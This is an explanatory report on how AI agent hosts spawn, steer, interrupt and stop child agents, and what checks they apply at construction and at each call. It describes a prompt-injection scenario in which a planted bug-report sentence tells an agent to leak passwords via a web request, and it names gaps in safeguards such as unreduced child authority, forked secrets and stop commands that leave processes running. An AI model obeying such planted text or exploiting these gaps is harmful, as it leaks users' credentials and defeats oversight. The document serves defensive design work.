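# How AI agents create and manage other agents through host calls, and what can be checked when an agent is built

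## What a host call is, and how one agent comes to run another

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file, run a program or send a message. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, and many now let a model start other agents, give them work, correct them and stop them.

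The host is the software around the model, which many engineers call the harness or the runtime. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 United Nations University report, defines it by four jobs: it mediates between the model's output and any outside action, keeps state between model calls, limits which actions can go ahead, and stores memory and recovery records outside the model.

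Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange between a model and its host. A developer's program sends the model a message and a list of tools, each with a name and a schema (a description of the inputs it accepts). If the model picks a tool, its reply contains the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The program reads the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back with its next request, repeating this until a reply contains no tool call. The model receives a tool's schema and result but never its code. Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers rather than the developer's machine, so the host's work can be split between two companies.

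Each action reaches the host as a request, so the host can check it and refuse before carrying it out. This check is called a gate. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of coding agents, lists the usual forms: permission checks, policy rules, argument validation, and a pause for human approval. Gates are optional, though, and a host without one will carry out destructive requests as well as harmless ones.

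A host call is a structured request that only the host can carry out. Starting a child agent, sending it a new instruction and stopping it are all host calls, because the host holds the child's conversation and controls when its model runs next. An ordinary shell command is not a host call in this sense, because the host just passes it to the operating system, as any program could.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a billing program that puts the wrong total on some invoices. The agent starts two other agents to help. A "reader" searches the code, the bug reports and a few web pages for the cause, and has no reason to change anything. A "tester" runs the program's tests after each attempted fix, which requires running commands. The first agent is the parent, and the reader and the tester are its children (most products call them subagents). A first agent, its children, their children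 and so on form an agent tree.

### Launching a program or making a host call

The parent can get its reader without requesting one from the host. An agent that can write files can write a prompt file, a text file describing a role, and an agent with a shell can start a second copy of the agent program and point it at that file. skills.sh's *Nested Claude Code*, a set of community instructions from March 2026, teaches this method and recommends it for jobs of more than five minutes and for children that need children of their own. The second reason is weaker now that Anthropic's *Subagents* describes children that start further children, down to a depth limit.

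*Detached Subagent Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an add-on by Leonard Sellem for Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent. The add-on gives the parent agent a single tool, which it calls like any other. Each call creates a temporary folder, puts a role description in it, optionally copies the repository, and launches a separate run of Codex from the command line.

In the shell version, the parent's host handles one line of text among hundreds. With Sellem's add-on, it handles an ordinary call to a tool named "delegate". Either way, the host may have no record that a new agent is running. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks at the host cover only the requests that pass through it. They miss what a program does once it has started, such as saving changes to a repository from inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. According to *Delegation*,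 htekdev's documentation of a small open-source host, the parent's policy checks do not run inside the child agent's separate process, the parent's budget does not count the child's work, and the audit trail ends at the parent.

That claim comes from a project defending its own design, and it is somewhat overstated. A second copy of Claude Code has its own host, with its own permission settings. Add-ons can also rebuild part of the missing record. Another tool that Vaughan covers tags each child with the ID of the session that started it and keeps other sessions away from that child. But the add-on holds that record, and the parent's host cannot use it to compare the child with the parent or to find and stop all the descendants.

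In a host call, the parent requests the reader in the same structured form it would use to request a web search. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent* feature for agent sessions, the host supplies the tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt children, and the developer only has to switch them on. The host creates the reader, gives it an ID and reports that ID in a stream of events. It also keeps a record of the request, which, according to OpenAI's reference, includes an ID for the request, the ID of the agent that made it and the task the child received. The Responses API is a different interface, with six actions for creating and managing agents. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for that API, an agent's name includes its parent's name, so the parent's reader would be /root/reader, and a tester that the reader started would be /root/reader/tester.

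Between the request and the running child there are several steps, and htekdev is unusually explicit about them:

1. The host checks that the request is well formed and looks up the role, if the request names one.
2. It compares the parent's depth in the tree with a maximum, and returns an error if the child would go too deep.
3. It runs the owner's hooks, small programs that can block the request or rewrite it, for instance by dropping a tool.
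4. It assembles the child from the tools that remain, attaches the parent's hooks and sets a cap on the number of tool rounds.
5. It runs the child, passes the result through a further set of hooks and returns it to the parent.

In the fourth step, the host constructs the child, fixing the new agent's model, instructions, tools, authority and limits. Some hosts enforce this strictly. In Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, the host sets an agent's capabilities once, at the start of a run. Sanchez explains in *When agents build agents* that an agent that writes itself a new capability on turn nine therefore cannot use it on turn ten, only in its next run.

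A host call gives the child an identity and a recorded parent, and it gives the host a point at which to allow or block the request. It also gives the parent a handle, which is a reference for reaching the child later. In Nous Research's *Subagent Lifecycle API*, the parent uses the handle to check on the child, redirect it or cancel it, and a forged handle gives no access. Cancelling asks the child to stop at the next safe point, and the host reports the child as cancelled only after it has observed the child end. Other handles give less reliable control. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that a background task's ID may refer only to a wrapper around the real process, so a stop command can report success while the process keeps running.

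Creating an agent through a host call does not improve the parent's judgment about what to delegate or the child's ability to do the work. OpenAI warns developers that a completed "create" action does not mean the child has finished its task. The call also provides no protection if the host's checks are too permissive. In the Responses API, all the agents in a tree have access to the same tools. OpenAI limits how many work at once (three by default), but sets no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of children. A reader created this way has a name, a recorded parent and every tool the tester has. Li and colleagues found something similar when they tested file access in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The host created the child properly but did not reduce its authority. In 45 of 45 runs, the child could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could.

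### When the host reads the role file

The two routes also mix. Claude Code defines its children in prompt files, and its host reads the top part of each file as settings. A file for the reader, on the pattern of the sample in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, could look like this:

```
---
name: reader
description: Finds the cause of a fault before anyone edits code
tools: Read, Grep, Glob, WebFetch
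model: sonnet
---
Find the cause of the fault you are given. Do not change any files.
```

The host enforces the "tools" line, so the reader gets only the four tools listed there, which read files, search them and fetch web pages. No wording further down can add another. The last line, "Do not change any files", is only a request to the model. The reader can't change files because the header lists no tool for doing so.

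Claude can write this file itself, so a model may draft the limits that the host then enforces. The host picks up the new file within a few seconds and uses it for the next child. Anthropic's walkthrough tells the user to open the file and confirm the header. This is sensible because the host ignores any header field it does not recognise and reports no error. For example, if someone leaves out the "tools" line and tries to withhold the editing tools with "disallowed_tools" instead of "disallowedTools", the child inherits its parent's editing tools.

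### Checks at construction and checks at each call

A construction-time check is a rule that the host applies to a request to build an agent, before that agent runs. In Claude Code, a person can start the parent with `Agent(reader, tester)` in its tools list. If the parent then asks for any other type of child, the request fails. Anthropic notes that the host ignores such a list of types in a child's own definition, so this check can't restrict which types of agent the child creates.

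A call-time check is a rule that the host applies to each action as an agent attempts it. In Anthropic's example, a child with access to a shell may read a database but not change it. Before each shell command, the host runs a short script that reads the command and signals a refusal if it would write to the database. The host then blocks the command and sends the child a message that only SELECT queries (the kind that read data) are allowed. On macOS and Linux, if the script hasn't been marked as executable, the check fails and blocks nothing.

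The tester shows why a fixed list of allowed tools is not a sufficient check. It needs a shell to run the tests, and a shell can do almost anything, so the list cannot separate the command that runs the test folder from the command that deletes it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) traces the problem to the way agents work. An agent usually receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it chooses its steps as it learns more. A list of tools determines what the agent can invoke, but not what it is authorized to do with those tools. A child agent can also keep running after its parent has changed the plan, so checking the call that started the child is not enough.

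Some rules are still most naturally checked when an agent is built. An agent's grant is the record of what it is permitted to do. Before a child agent is created, the host can compare its grant with its parent's and refuse it if it is larger. This rule is called narrowing.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a boundary

Telling the reader agent what not to do isn't enough to protect it from prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads gets the model to follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose the reader agent opens a bug report from a stranger, and a sentence in it tells any AI agent to include the project's passwords in its next web request. That sentence arrives in the same stream of text as the agent's own instructions, and current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*,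 from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command, and programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's warning that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that defenders should work on reducing the damage.

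Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion using three criteria that James Anderson set in 1972 for any mechanism that guards access to a computer's resources. Every access must go through the mechanism, whatever it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify. The instruction "Do not change any files" fails all three. The model may not comply, the stranger's text shares the input with the rule and can override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network and establish in advance what effect the sentence will have. This conclusion rests on reasoning, as the paper reports no success rates for attacks. Developers can also train models to rank their instructions above text from outside, which Li and colleagues say partly meets the first criterion. That should make failures rarer, but the rule still depends on the model's compliance, and an attacker can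 keep trying.

Developers nonetheless put many rules into prompt files. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and extracted 2,116 statements. Language models labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. The study classed 64% of the statements as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something an agent does ("Never push to main directly" is one). Of those policies, 83% concern things that software could observe, such as a command, the contents of a file or the order of events. The other 17% concern only reasoning, communication or style. So software could in principle check most of these rules. Without a check, they depend on a model that complies most of the time.

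A gate in the host limits what the planted sentence can do. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built a host at Amazon around this idea, and they write in *L3M* that injected text can change what the model asks for but not what it may do. The reader might now ask to delete the test folder, but it has no tool for that. How much this helps depends on what the gate covers. The reader does have a tool for fetching web pages, and a web request can carry a password out in the address. Its report may also pass the planted sentence to the parent, which has more tools.

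### What different kinds of evidence can show

Documentation of deployed systems is the best source for which host calls exist at a given date and which checks a vendor says it applies, but it cannot establish that the software behaves as described. Formal models and proofs can rule out a failure in every case the model covers, including cases no tester would think of, but they don't cover cases outside the model. For example, Eisenach and colleagues prove that a file tool in their host cannot name a path outside the agent's folders, but the proof covers only the text of the path. Links that redirect to another place on the disk need a separate check while the agent runs.

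Tests of enforcement software show what a particular version did when someone tried to get past it, but few of these tests are large. Li and colleagues ran most of their tests with a real model five times each, and they point out that getting the same result all five times is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Experiments on agent behaviour can show whether models use host calls well, for instance whether a parent stops a child that has gone wrong, though the results are specific to the models and tasks tested. Reports from large runs are the only evidence of what happens when many agents work together for days, but they often come from the company that ran the agents and rarely include a comparison run.

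## What current systems let a parent do to a child

A parent agent can create children, delegate work to them, edit what they do and interrupt them. Vendors mean different things by these words. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, an interrupted child keeps its conversation and can go back to work. In Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, an interrupt ends the child, and the parent gets whatever the child had produced. The vendors' documentation is detailed enough to show these differences, but it covers only what each host offers, and a model may still use those powers badly.

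### Creating a child and giving it a task

OpenAI's Responses API has a beta multi-agent mode that gives the model six host calls. In the table, a turn is the work an agent does from receiving a task to giving an answer. An agent's context is the text its model works from, mainly the conversation so far.

| Host call | Effect |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a child and gives it its first task |
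| `send_message` | Queues a message for an existing agent without starting a turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing agent more work and starts or resumes its turn |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update in the caller's own mailbox |
| `interrupt_agent` | Ends another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Returns the agent tree, with each agent's status and latest task message |

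OpenAI's servers carry out all six calls. The developer's program receives a record of each call but must not run it or reply to it. The program still runs any tools the developer defined, such as a command that tests the billing program. OpenAI also gives every agent in the tree instructions that explain the calls and state that all the agents are equally capable. Developers can add to these instructions but not remove them.

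The billing repair could go like this, with the parent under the name /root:

1. The parent calls `spawn_agent` with the name "reader" and the task of finding out why some invoices show the wrong total. The host returns the child's full name, /root/reader.
2. A second `spawn_agent` call creates /root/tester, which has to run the existing tests and list the failures before any code changes.
3. The parent calls `wait_agent` until both children have answered. The tester lists four failures. The reader reports that the program rounds each price before it applies the discount. The host delivers a child's final answer to its parent automatically, so neither child needs to send it.
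4. The parent corrects the rounding and calls `followup_task` to have the tester run the tests again. The tester still has its first list in context and can compare.
5. While the tests run, the parent works out that only invoices with large discounts were wrong. It uses `send_message` to ask the tester to report on those separately.
6. The parent then finds that it edited an outdated copy of the file, which makes the test run pointless. It calls `interrupt_agent`, and the tester's turn ends. After fixing the right file, the parent calls `followup_task` again, and the tester goes back to work with its context intact.
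7. The parent calls `list_agents`, sees that no child is still working, and reports to the developer.

In the developer's record, the first of these calls would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "action": "spawn_agent",
  "arguments": {"task_name": "reader", "fork_turns": "all", "message": "enc_..."},
  "agent": {"agent_name": "/root"}
}
```

The record shows which agent created which, but OpenAI encrypts the message, so the developer cannot read the reader's task there.

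Step 3 can get stuck over an ordinary HTTP connection. The server's response ends only when every active agent has either finished or paused for a tool that the developer's program must run. The program then sends the tool's output in its next request. Suppose the tester has paused for the test command while the parent is waiting in `wait_agent`. The parent has neither finished nor paused for such a tool, so the response cannot end and the output cannot arrive. OpenAI's TypeScript sample avoids this by instructing the root agent to finish its turn without calling `wait_agent`, which works only if the model complies. A WebSocket connection avoids the problem because the program can send the output while the response is still open.

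Systems differ in how much the parent decides about a new child. In OpenAI's mode, the parent sets the name, the task and the amount of context, and everything else is the same for the whole tree. In Genkit, a framework from Google's Firebase, the parent picks from agents that the developer defined. According to Genkit's *Multi-agent delegation*, each agent appears to the model as a separate tool, with a name such as `delegate_to_researcher`. OpenClaw, an agent program that people can talk to through chat services such as Telegram and Discord, lets the parent decide much more. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* lists more than twenty parameters for a new child, including its model, its working folder and a time limit.

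Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, supports two kinds of child, which Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* calls predefined and inline. The developer fixes a predefined agent's model, instructions and tools in advance. The parent defines an inline agent when it delegates the work, and that agent uses the parent's model and tools. Inline agents are on by default, so a developer who wants only predefined children has to switch them off. Hosts also restrict what a child may receive, as the next section describes.

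A parent can also create many children at once. In what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows, the parent writes a program that starts agents in stages and merges their answers. Anthropic's server runs the program, so the parent can do other work. The program passes results from one agent to the next without putting them in the parent's context, which makes the method suitable for jobs such as checking two thousand old invoices for the rounding fault. However, the parent cannot send follow-up messages to these agents, and runs start without an approval step. Anthropic suggests telling the agent to describe its plan and wait for permission, but adds that nothing enforces this. In April 2026, Codex had a simpler version, which OpenAI's *Multi-agents* describes as experimental. The parent supplied a spreadsheet and an instruction with blanks, and the host started one child per row.

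### What the child knows when it starts

A new child begins with either an empty conversation or a copy of its parent's. In Hermes, it begins with an empty one. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* warns that a child receives only what the parent writes in two fields, "goal" and "context", plus any instruction files in the project folder. Its example of a bad request is "Fix the error", which doesn't identify the error. The good version gives the file, the line, the error message and what triggers the error.

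OpenClaw supports both methods. An "isolated" child, the default outside chat threads, starts with a clean transcript. A "fork" gets a copy of the parent's conversation, including the user's current request and the results of completed tool calls. If the conversation is too long to copy, the host starts the child isolated and includes a note in its reply. A parent that assumes the copy succeeded may give the child too short a briefing. OpenAI's `fork_turns` setting serves the same purpose, and the sample call sets it to "all". Genkit can forward a fixed number of recent messages, but only to children that keep no session of their own.

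Copying the parent's context saves the parent from writing a good briefing, but it uses more tokens and passes on whatever the parent has picked up, including mistaken theories about the fault. A more serious problem is that it can pass on secrets. OpenClaw notes that forked children running on Codex receive earlier tool output with secrets unmasked. If the parent had opened a settings file containing a database password, a forked reader would have that password in its context while it fetched web pages, and a planted instruction could get it to send the password out, whereas a fresh reader would not have the password. OpenClaw advises using forks sparingly, mainly because a fork doesn't replace a clear task description.

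A child can have its own conversation and still share its parent's files. In the Agents API, OpenAI's other interface for multi-agent work, the parent and its children share one set of files, and creating a child does not create a new environment. Anthropic's managed agents also share files, along with stored credentials. A child could therefore open a file while the parent is halfway through changing it. OpenClaw can give a child its own checkout of the repository, and Cloudflare gives each child its own database, according to Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*.

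### How the parent waits

*Spawn, keep working, pick up the answer later* (Gubsky, 2026) describes three ways a parent can run a child in Loomcycle, a runtime for agents. By default, the parent blocks, doing nothing until the child answers. It can instead detach the child, which then runs on its own, and the parent never receives the result. Since October 2026, the parent can also poll. The call immediately returns an ID and the state "running", and the parent does other work and requests the answer later. One request can collect answers from several children and wait up to a set time for the slow ones.

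Polling needs a host that keeps track of children when the parent is gone. Gubsky writes that Loomcycle's children keep running when the parent pauses, the system restarts or the parent moves to another server. Before this release, a detached child stuck in a loop used up tokens until an operator noticed, so Loomcycle added an optional time limit that ends the run. It also added keys that a parent can attach to its requests for children. If the parent asks for a tester and the network fails before the reply arrives, it can repeat the request with the same key and be connected to the first tester instead of creating a second.

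In OpenClaw, the host pushes a child's result to the parent, and *Sub-agent slash command* tells agents not to check a child's status in a loop. A parent that needs the answer calls `sessions_yield`, which ends its turn, and the child's result arrives as its next message. This saves the model calls that repeated checks would use. A parent that needs one particular result within its current turn can use a separate wait of up to 60 seconds.

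Hermes also pushes results. By default, a parent that starts several children in one request gets a single message after all the children finish. Nous Research explains that separate delivery could wake the parent up to 15 times for a 15-task request, which broke up long jobs. One slow child therefore delays the results of the others. Genkit lets the parent choose between waiting for every task and waiting for whichever finishes first.

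### Four meanings of "edit"

Documentation uses similar words for four different changes to a child: giving it a new task, steering it while it works, rewriting its stored definition, and changing its tools or authority. They take effect at different times, and the first two change only the text that the model reads.

**A new task** can go to a child that has finished or stopped, as the parent did with `followup_task` in step 4. This works because the host keeps the conversation after the work ends. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* distinguishes a run, which ends, from a session, which does not. With Genkit's `continue_task`, a child that failed or was stopped early resumes from its last saved progress, and the parent can add new instructions. If the child completed its task, the parent must give new instructions, since a bare retry would only repeat the work.

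**Steering** reaches a child in the middle of its work. Suppose the reader is searching the tax code when the parent learns that the discount is at fault. In Hermes, the parent makes a call like this one:

```
{"action": "steer", "subagent_id": "sa-0-1a2b3c4d",
 "message": "Leave the tax code and look at discounts."}
```

The host queues the correction and lets any tool call in progress finish. It then appends the correction to the result of that call, and the child reads it as a message from the user. If the call returned a stranger's bug report, the correction comes directly after the report in the same block of text.

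A steering message can arrive too late. Hermes's reply of "queued" means only that the host accepted the text before the child finished. If the child had already written its final answer, the host attaches the unread text to the result, marked `missed_steer`, so the parent knows that the child worked from the old instructions. Few other systems document this case as clearly. OpenAI describes `send_message` as queueing a message, so it is unclear whether the tester in step 5 would read the request before finishing its report.

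OpenClaw has three modes for messages to a child. "Steer" adds guidance to a running child and fails if the child is idle, "followup" starts or queues another turn, and "notify" leaves a note for the next turn without waking the child. Restarting the host erases these notes. As in Hermes, OpenClaw lets a running tool call finish before ordinary steering takes effect, so steering can't stop a command the child has already started, such as one that deletes the wrong folder.

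**Rewriting a stored definition** usually affects only future children. When a developer lists a predefined child in Anthropic's managed service, the host pins a particular version of it. Later changes to the child's definition have no effect until the developer points the parent to the new version, and sessions already open keep the old settings. Anthropic's programming reference describes each child's thread as carrying a snapshot of the child's definition, taken at creation. In OpenAI's Agents API, changes to a stored agent likewise apply to new sessions.

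This protects a running job from changes halfway through, but it also delays corrections. If a developer finds an editing tool in the reader's definition and deletes it, readers that are already running still have the tool, so the developer has to stop them as well.

**Changing tools or authority** is the least common of the four. None of OpenAI's six calls does it, and neither does Hermes's steering call. The closest example is Fabric, a framework in which the developer writes an agent as a function and the host runs that function again before each interaction. Fabric's *Dynamic Agents and Hooks* calls this rendering. The function reads saved values and returns the agent's instructions, model and tools for the next interaction. For the billing repair, a simplified version could be:

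```
const [phase] = usePersistentState('phase', 'diagnose');
useModel(phase === 'diagnose' ? smallModel : largeModel);
useTool(readFiles);
if (phase === 'repair') useTool(editFiles);
return `Complete the ${phase} phase.`;
```

When a tool sets the saved phase to "repair", the agent gets a larger model and the editing tool at its next interaction. The host records the change and notifies the model. A tool that fails cannot change the phase. The model can trigger this switch by calling the right tool, but only between versions the developer wrote.

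Fabric keeps the agent's policy outside this function. The policy governs access to files, the shell, the network and credentials, and it stays in force however often the host renders the agent. Adding `editFiles` therefore doesn't let the agent write to files if the policy forbids it. But a fixed policy must be broad enough for the most demanding phase, so during diagnosis only the absence of `editFiles` prevents edits. An agent with a shell in both phases could change files in either. An edit to the agent that adds tools may therefore need its own check, as a new child does.

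Fabric's example also doesn't show a parent editing a child, because the agent that changes is the top-level one. Its children cannot keep saved values or choose their own isolated environment, and the parent's function decides only whether a given child is available. No system described here has a documented call that lets a parent model give a running child an extra tool.

### Four ways to stop a child

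**Ending the turn** is the mildest thing a parent can do to a child. OpenAI's `interrupt_agent` stops what the child is doing and keeps its context, as in step 6. None of the six calls deletes a child. OpenAI describes the target of `interrupt_agent` as "another agent", which is broader than the caller's children, and its instructions to every agent do not narrow that description.

**A request to cancel** depends on the child's loop reaching a point where it can stop. Hermes provides this in two forms. The parent model can use a "stop" action, which ends the child before its next step and returns its partial result. Plugins, which are add-on programs, use a separate interface with more detailed reporting. Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API* defines nine states for it:

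| Stage | States |
|---|---|
| Not finished | PENDING, STARTING, RUNNING |
| Asked to stop | CANCEL_REQUESTED |
| Finished | SUCCEEDED, FAILED, INTERRUPTED, CANCELLED |
| No valid information | UNKNOWN |

CANCEL_REQUESTED is useful because a child may keep working after cancellation is requested. Without this state, a plugin could mistake the request for a completed cancellation and start a second tester while the first was still changing the test database. Genkit has a similar state, "aborting", and a task in this state may still end as completed if its last turn finishes.

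A parent also needs a safe way to identify a child. In Hermes, a plugin uses the opaque handle described earlier, which it can save for later but does not interpret. The host returns UNKNOWN for a forged handle, and even a genuine handle does not let a plugin steer the child if the handle belongs to another parent's session. The parent model uses plain IDs, and the host accepts only those of children in the caller's own tree. Genkit's shared tools accept only task IDs that the host issued in the same conversation, so that planted text cannot direct the model to somebody else's task.

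**A forced stop** ends the running child immediately. Cloudflare's `abortSubAgent` does this but keeps the child's stored data, and the child starts again the next time the parent calls it. `deleteSubAgent` also erases the data. Both are functions in the developer's code, so the model can use them only if the developer builds a tool around them. An immediate stop is the right choice for a child that ignores requests, but it can leave outside work half done, such as a test database that the tester had emptied but not yet refilled.

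If a background child in Hermes shows no activity for 450 seconds, or 1,200 seconds during a tool call, the host sends an interrupt request and gives the child 120 seconds to stop. If it doesn't stop, the host reports it as "stalled" and frees its place for new work. For a child whose parent is waiting, the host reports in an error message that it "abandoned" the pending worker. The parent can move on in both cases, but some of the child's processes may still be running.

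**A stop that spreads** also stops the child's own children. Cloudflare's abort and delete functions both do this. In Hermes, stopping a child that is waiting for its own workers interrupts the workers first, then adds their partial results to the child's. If the stop didn't spread, stopping a tester that had started three helpers would leave the helpers running with no parent to report to.

In OpenClaw, whether a stop spreads depends on the command. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* sets out the following rules:

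| Event | What happens to the children |
|---|---|
| A person types `/stop` in the parent's chat | The host cancels the whole active tree |
| A program calls `chat.abort` and names a run | The host cancels that run's children and their descendants |
| A program calls `chat.abort` without naming a run | The children continue |
| The parent finishes, yields or times out | The children continue |

The third rule is easy to get wrong because leaving out the run stops less, even though it looks like a broader request. OpenClaw treats incomplete stops as errors, and `/stop` reports how many children stopped and how many failed to stop.

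Stopping an agent does not always stop the programs it started. When Hermes closes a child, it also ends the child's remaining background programs, except any the child has handed to its parent. A child can hand over up to three. OpenClaw's stop command stops an agent and its ordinary commands, but leaves running any commands the agent deliberately started in the background.

Restarting the host also stops children, and the systems recover differently. Hermes's plugin interface keeps its records in memory for one hour, so a plugin that tries to reconnect after a restart gets the reply RECONNECT_UNAVAILABLE. The host never starts a replacement child. Hermes saves the finished results of children that the parent model started in a database, and can still deliver them after a restart. It marks a child that was running as "unknown" because it cannot prove which of the child's actions took effect.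 This is inconvenient but cautious, since a second tester might repeat a command that the first had already completed.

After a restart, OpenClaw resumes a child only if the host has first restored the current authority of the person who started the work. The child checks any tool calls with an uncertain outcome before it continues. OpenClaw does not resume a child that someone explicitly stopped.

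### What comes back to the parent

In most of these systems, the parent receives the child's final answer but not its full conversation. The host can add its own facts, which are more reliable than the child's account. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent announce* lists what the parent receives, including the child's identity, the task, a status and the answer's text. The host sets the status based on how the run ended, never on what the model wrote. If the tester writes "all tests pass" and then runs out of time, the parent receives a timeout status. If a child ends normally without an answer, the parent receives the status "ok" and the result "(no output)", and OpenClaw does not count the task as finished.

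Hermes applies the same idea to background programs. A tester may report that it left a monitoring program running, although the host shut that program down when the tester finished. The host therefore lists the programs it ended, so the parent does not have to rely on the tester's report.

The parent can also ask for an answer in a fixed format. In Hermes, the parent supplies a schema and the host checks the answer against it. If the check fails, the child gets one chance to correct the answer. If the second answer also fails, the host still passes on the text but marks it as invalid, so that the child's work is not lost. Loomcycle can return the status, the answer and the cost as separate fields. With a schema, the host can check that the tester returned a list of failed tests, but not that the list is right.

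The answer may also contain instructions, whether the child wrote them or copied them from a web page. OpenClaw treats a child's output as a report for the parent to assess, not as a user instruction, and its rule is that the output "cannot override system, developer, or user policy". The host marks the text as coming from a child, escapes it to make it harder to mistake for the host's own text, and tells the parent to verify the result before deciding whether the job is done.

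These measures don't guarantee that a parent will ignore instructions in a child's report. The host controls the label, but the parent's model still reads the text, and the NCSC's warning about prompt injection applies to a child's report as much as to a web page. If the reader's report repeats the planted sentence about passwords, the label should make the parent less likely to obey it. If the parent tries to obey it anyway, only a check on the parent's tool calls can stop it.

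### The powers, system by system

Each date below is when the documentation matched the description here or when the vendor published it. Most of these products change every few weeks. A dash means the documentation does not describe the power, though the system may still have it.

| System | Date | Create and delegate | Edit | Interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | 22 Nov 2026 | Children share the parent's model and tools; the parent sets the task and how much context to copy | New task; queued message | Ends the turn and keeps the context |
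| OpenAI, Agents API | 27 Oct 2026 | Children share the parent's files | Messages; changes to a stored agent reach new sessions only | Interrupt call |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | 11 Nov 2026 | Predefined or inline children; programs that run many agents | Follow-up tasks; the host pins stored definitions by version | Developers can interrupt a child's thread |
| Nous Research, Hermes Agent | 23–25 Oct 2026 | Fresh context; background work by default | Steering, with a report if it arrives too late | Request to stop, which spreads to waiting workers |
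| OpenClaw | 25 Oct 2026 | Fresh or copied context; the parent can set the model, folder and time limit | Steering, new task or note for later | Cancel call that spreads; other stop commands vary |
| Gubsky, Loomcycle | 8 Oct 2026 | Wait, detach or poll | — | Time limit on a run |
| Fabric | 11 Aug 2026 | Named specialists, which the parent's function can switch on | The host redefines the top-level agent before each interaction, under a fixed policy | Cancels a delegated task if the caller disconnects |
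| Genkit | 10 Nov 2026 | Children that the developer defined; blocking or background work | New task, or retry from saved progress | Request to stop, which saves progress |
| Cloudflare | 29 Jul 2026 | The developer's code creates children, each with its own database | — | Forced stop or deletion, both of which spread |

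## What current systems check when an agent is built

A host can refuse to create an agent because the parent lacks permission to start it, the tree of agents is already too deep or too crowded, or the child would get tools it shouldn't have. OpenClaw checks for all three, while OpenAI's hosted mode has very few checks.

### Who may start which agent

x1agent, a platform that runs each agent session in its own container, has the strictest rule about who may start whom. By default, an agent there cannot start any other agent. x1agent's *Orchestration* describes a permission called a spawn grant, which is a database row naming one parent and one child. In the billing repair, the parent would need one row for the reader and another for the tester. If it tried to start a third agent, such as one that deploys code, the host would return the error `agent_not_permitted`.

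Only a person can issue these grants, because the server accepts them only from a logged-in user. An agent that needs another child can call `request_grant`, which shows the user a dialog for approving the child for that session. Users issue permanent grants from a settings page. The host also refuses to start an agent in a different workspace. If a parent crashes and repeats a request that already went through, the host rejects the duplicate.

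The host looks up the grant at every request, so revoking a grant immediately blocks new children. But the host writes the list of agents a parent may start into the parent's prompt only once, at the start of the session. After a revocation, the parent still sees the revoked agent's name and may keep requesting it. x1agent labels this problem "Documented, not fixed" and acknowledges that it can confuse the agent.

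A spawn grant controls which agent starts, but not what that agent can access. Child agents on x1agent can clone and push to the same repositories as their parent, so a reader agent that the user approved to find faults could also push code.

In OpenClaw, an operator can set up several named agents, each with its own folder and credentials, and a parent can start a child that runs as one of the others. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, both the operator's list of permitted targets, `subagents.allowAgents`, and the requester's role must allow this. The list matters because the host loads credentials by the child's name, not its parent's. A child that runs as a "payments" agent gets the payments credentials even if its parent has none. Every child can also fall back on the credentials that all agents share, and OpenClaw has no setting to prevent this.

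OpenClaw has stricter checks for private memory. When the host creates a child, it records the parent and whether the owner of the installation made the request. The model cannot supply or alter these facts. A child that runs as a different agent gets access to private memory only if the owner started it from their own direct chat, so a child started at the request of a stranger in a group chat gets no access.

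### How deep and how many

Limits on depth and number are the simplest checks, since the host only has to count. By default, OpenClaw allows five levels below the main agent and five active children per agent. Together, these limits still allow 3,905 agents below the main one (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). A third limit, of eight child runs at once, doesn't lower that total because OpenClaw applies it to each parent separately.

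A cap on the total number of agents in a session limits growth better than caps on depth and children per parent. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a team at JP Morgan Chase used a language model to translate Codex from Rust into Python. Their version allows five levels, ten children per parent and 100 agents per session. Without the session cap, the other two limits would permit more than 100,000 agents. With it, the tree reaches its maximum before the second level is full. The paper gives these numbers in one sentence and reports no test of them, since its benchmarks measure how well the agent completes coding tasks. The original Codex may not have the same limits, because the team added some multi-agent features of its own.

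Reported values for Claude Code differ because Anthropic changed them several times in 2026:

| Date | Nesting | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| June | Introduced, with up to five levels | — |
| July | Off by default | 20 children running at once |
| August | A depth limit still applies | Anthropic removes a cap of 200 children per session |
| Late November | Three levels by default | 20 running at once, with no cap on the total |

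In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) gave runaway trees as the reason for the June limit. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported the July change, and Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) explained that the cap of 200 had caused long sessions to refuse new children. Anthropic's documentation lists the current values. Users can change both remaining limits with environment variables, which are settings they give the program when it starts.

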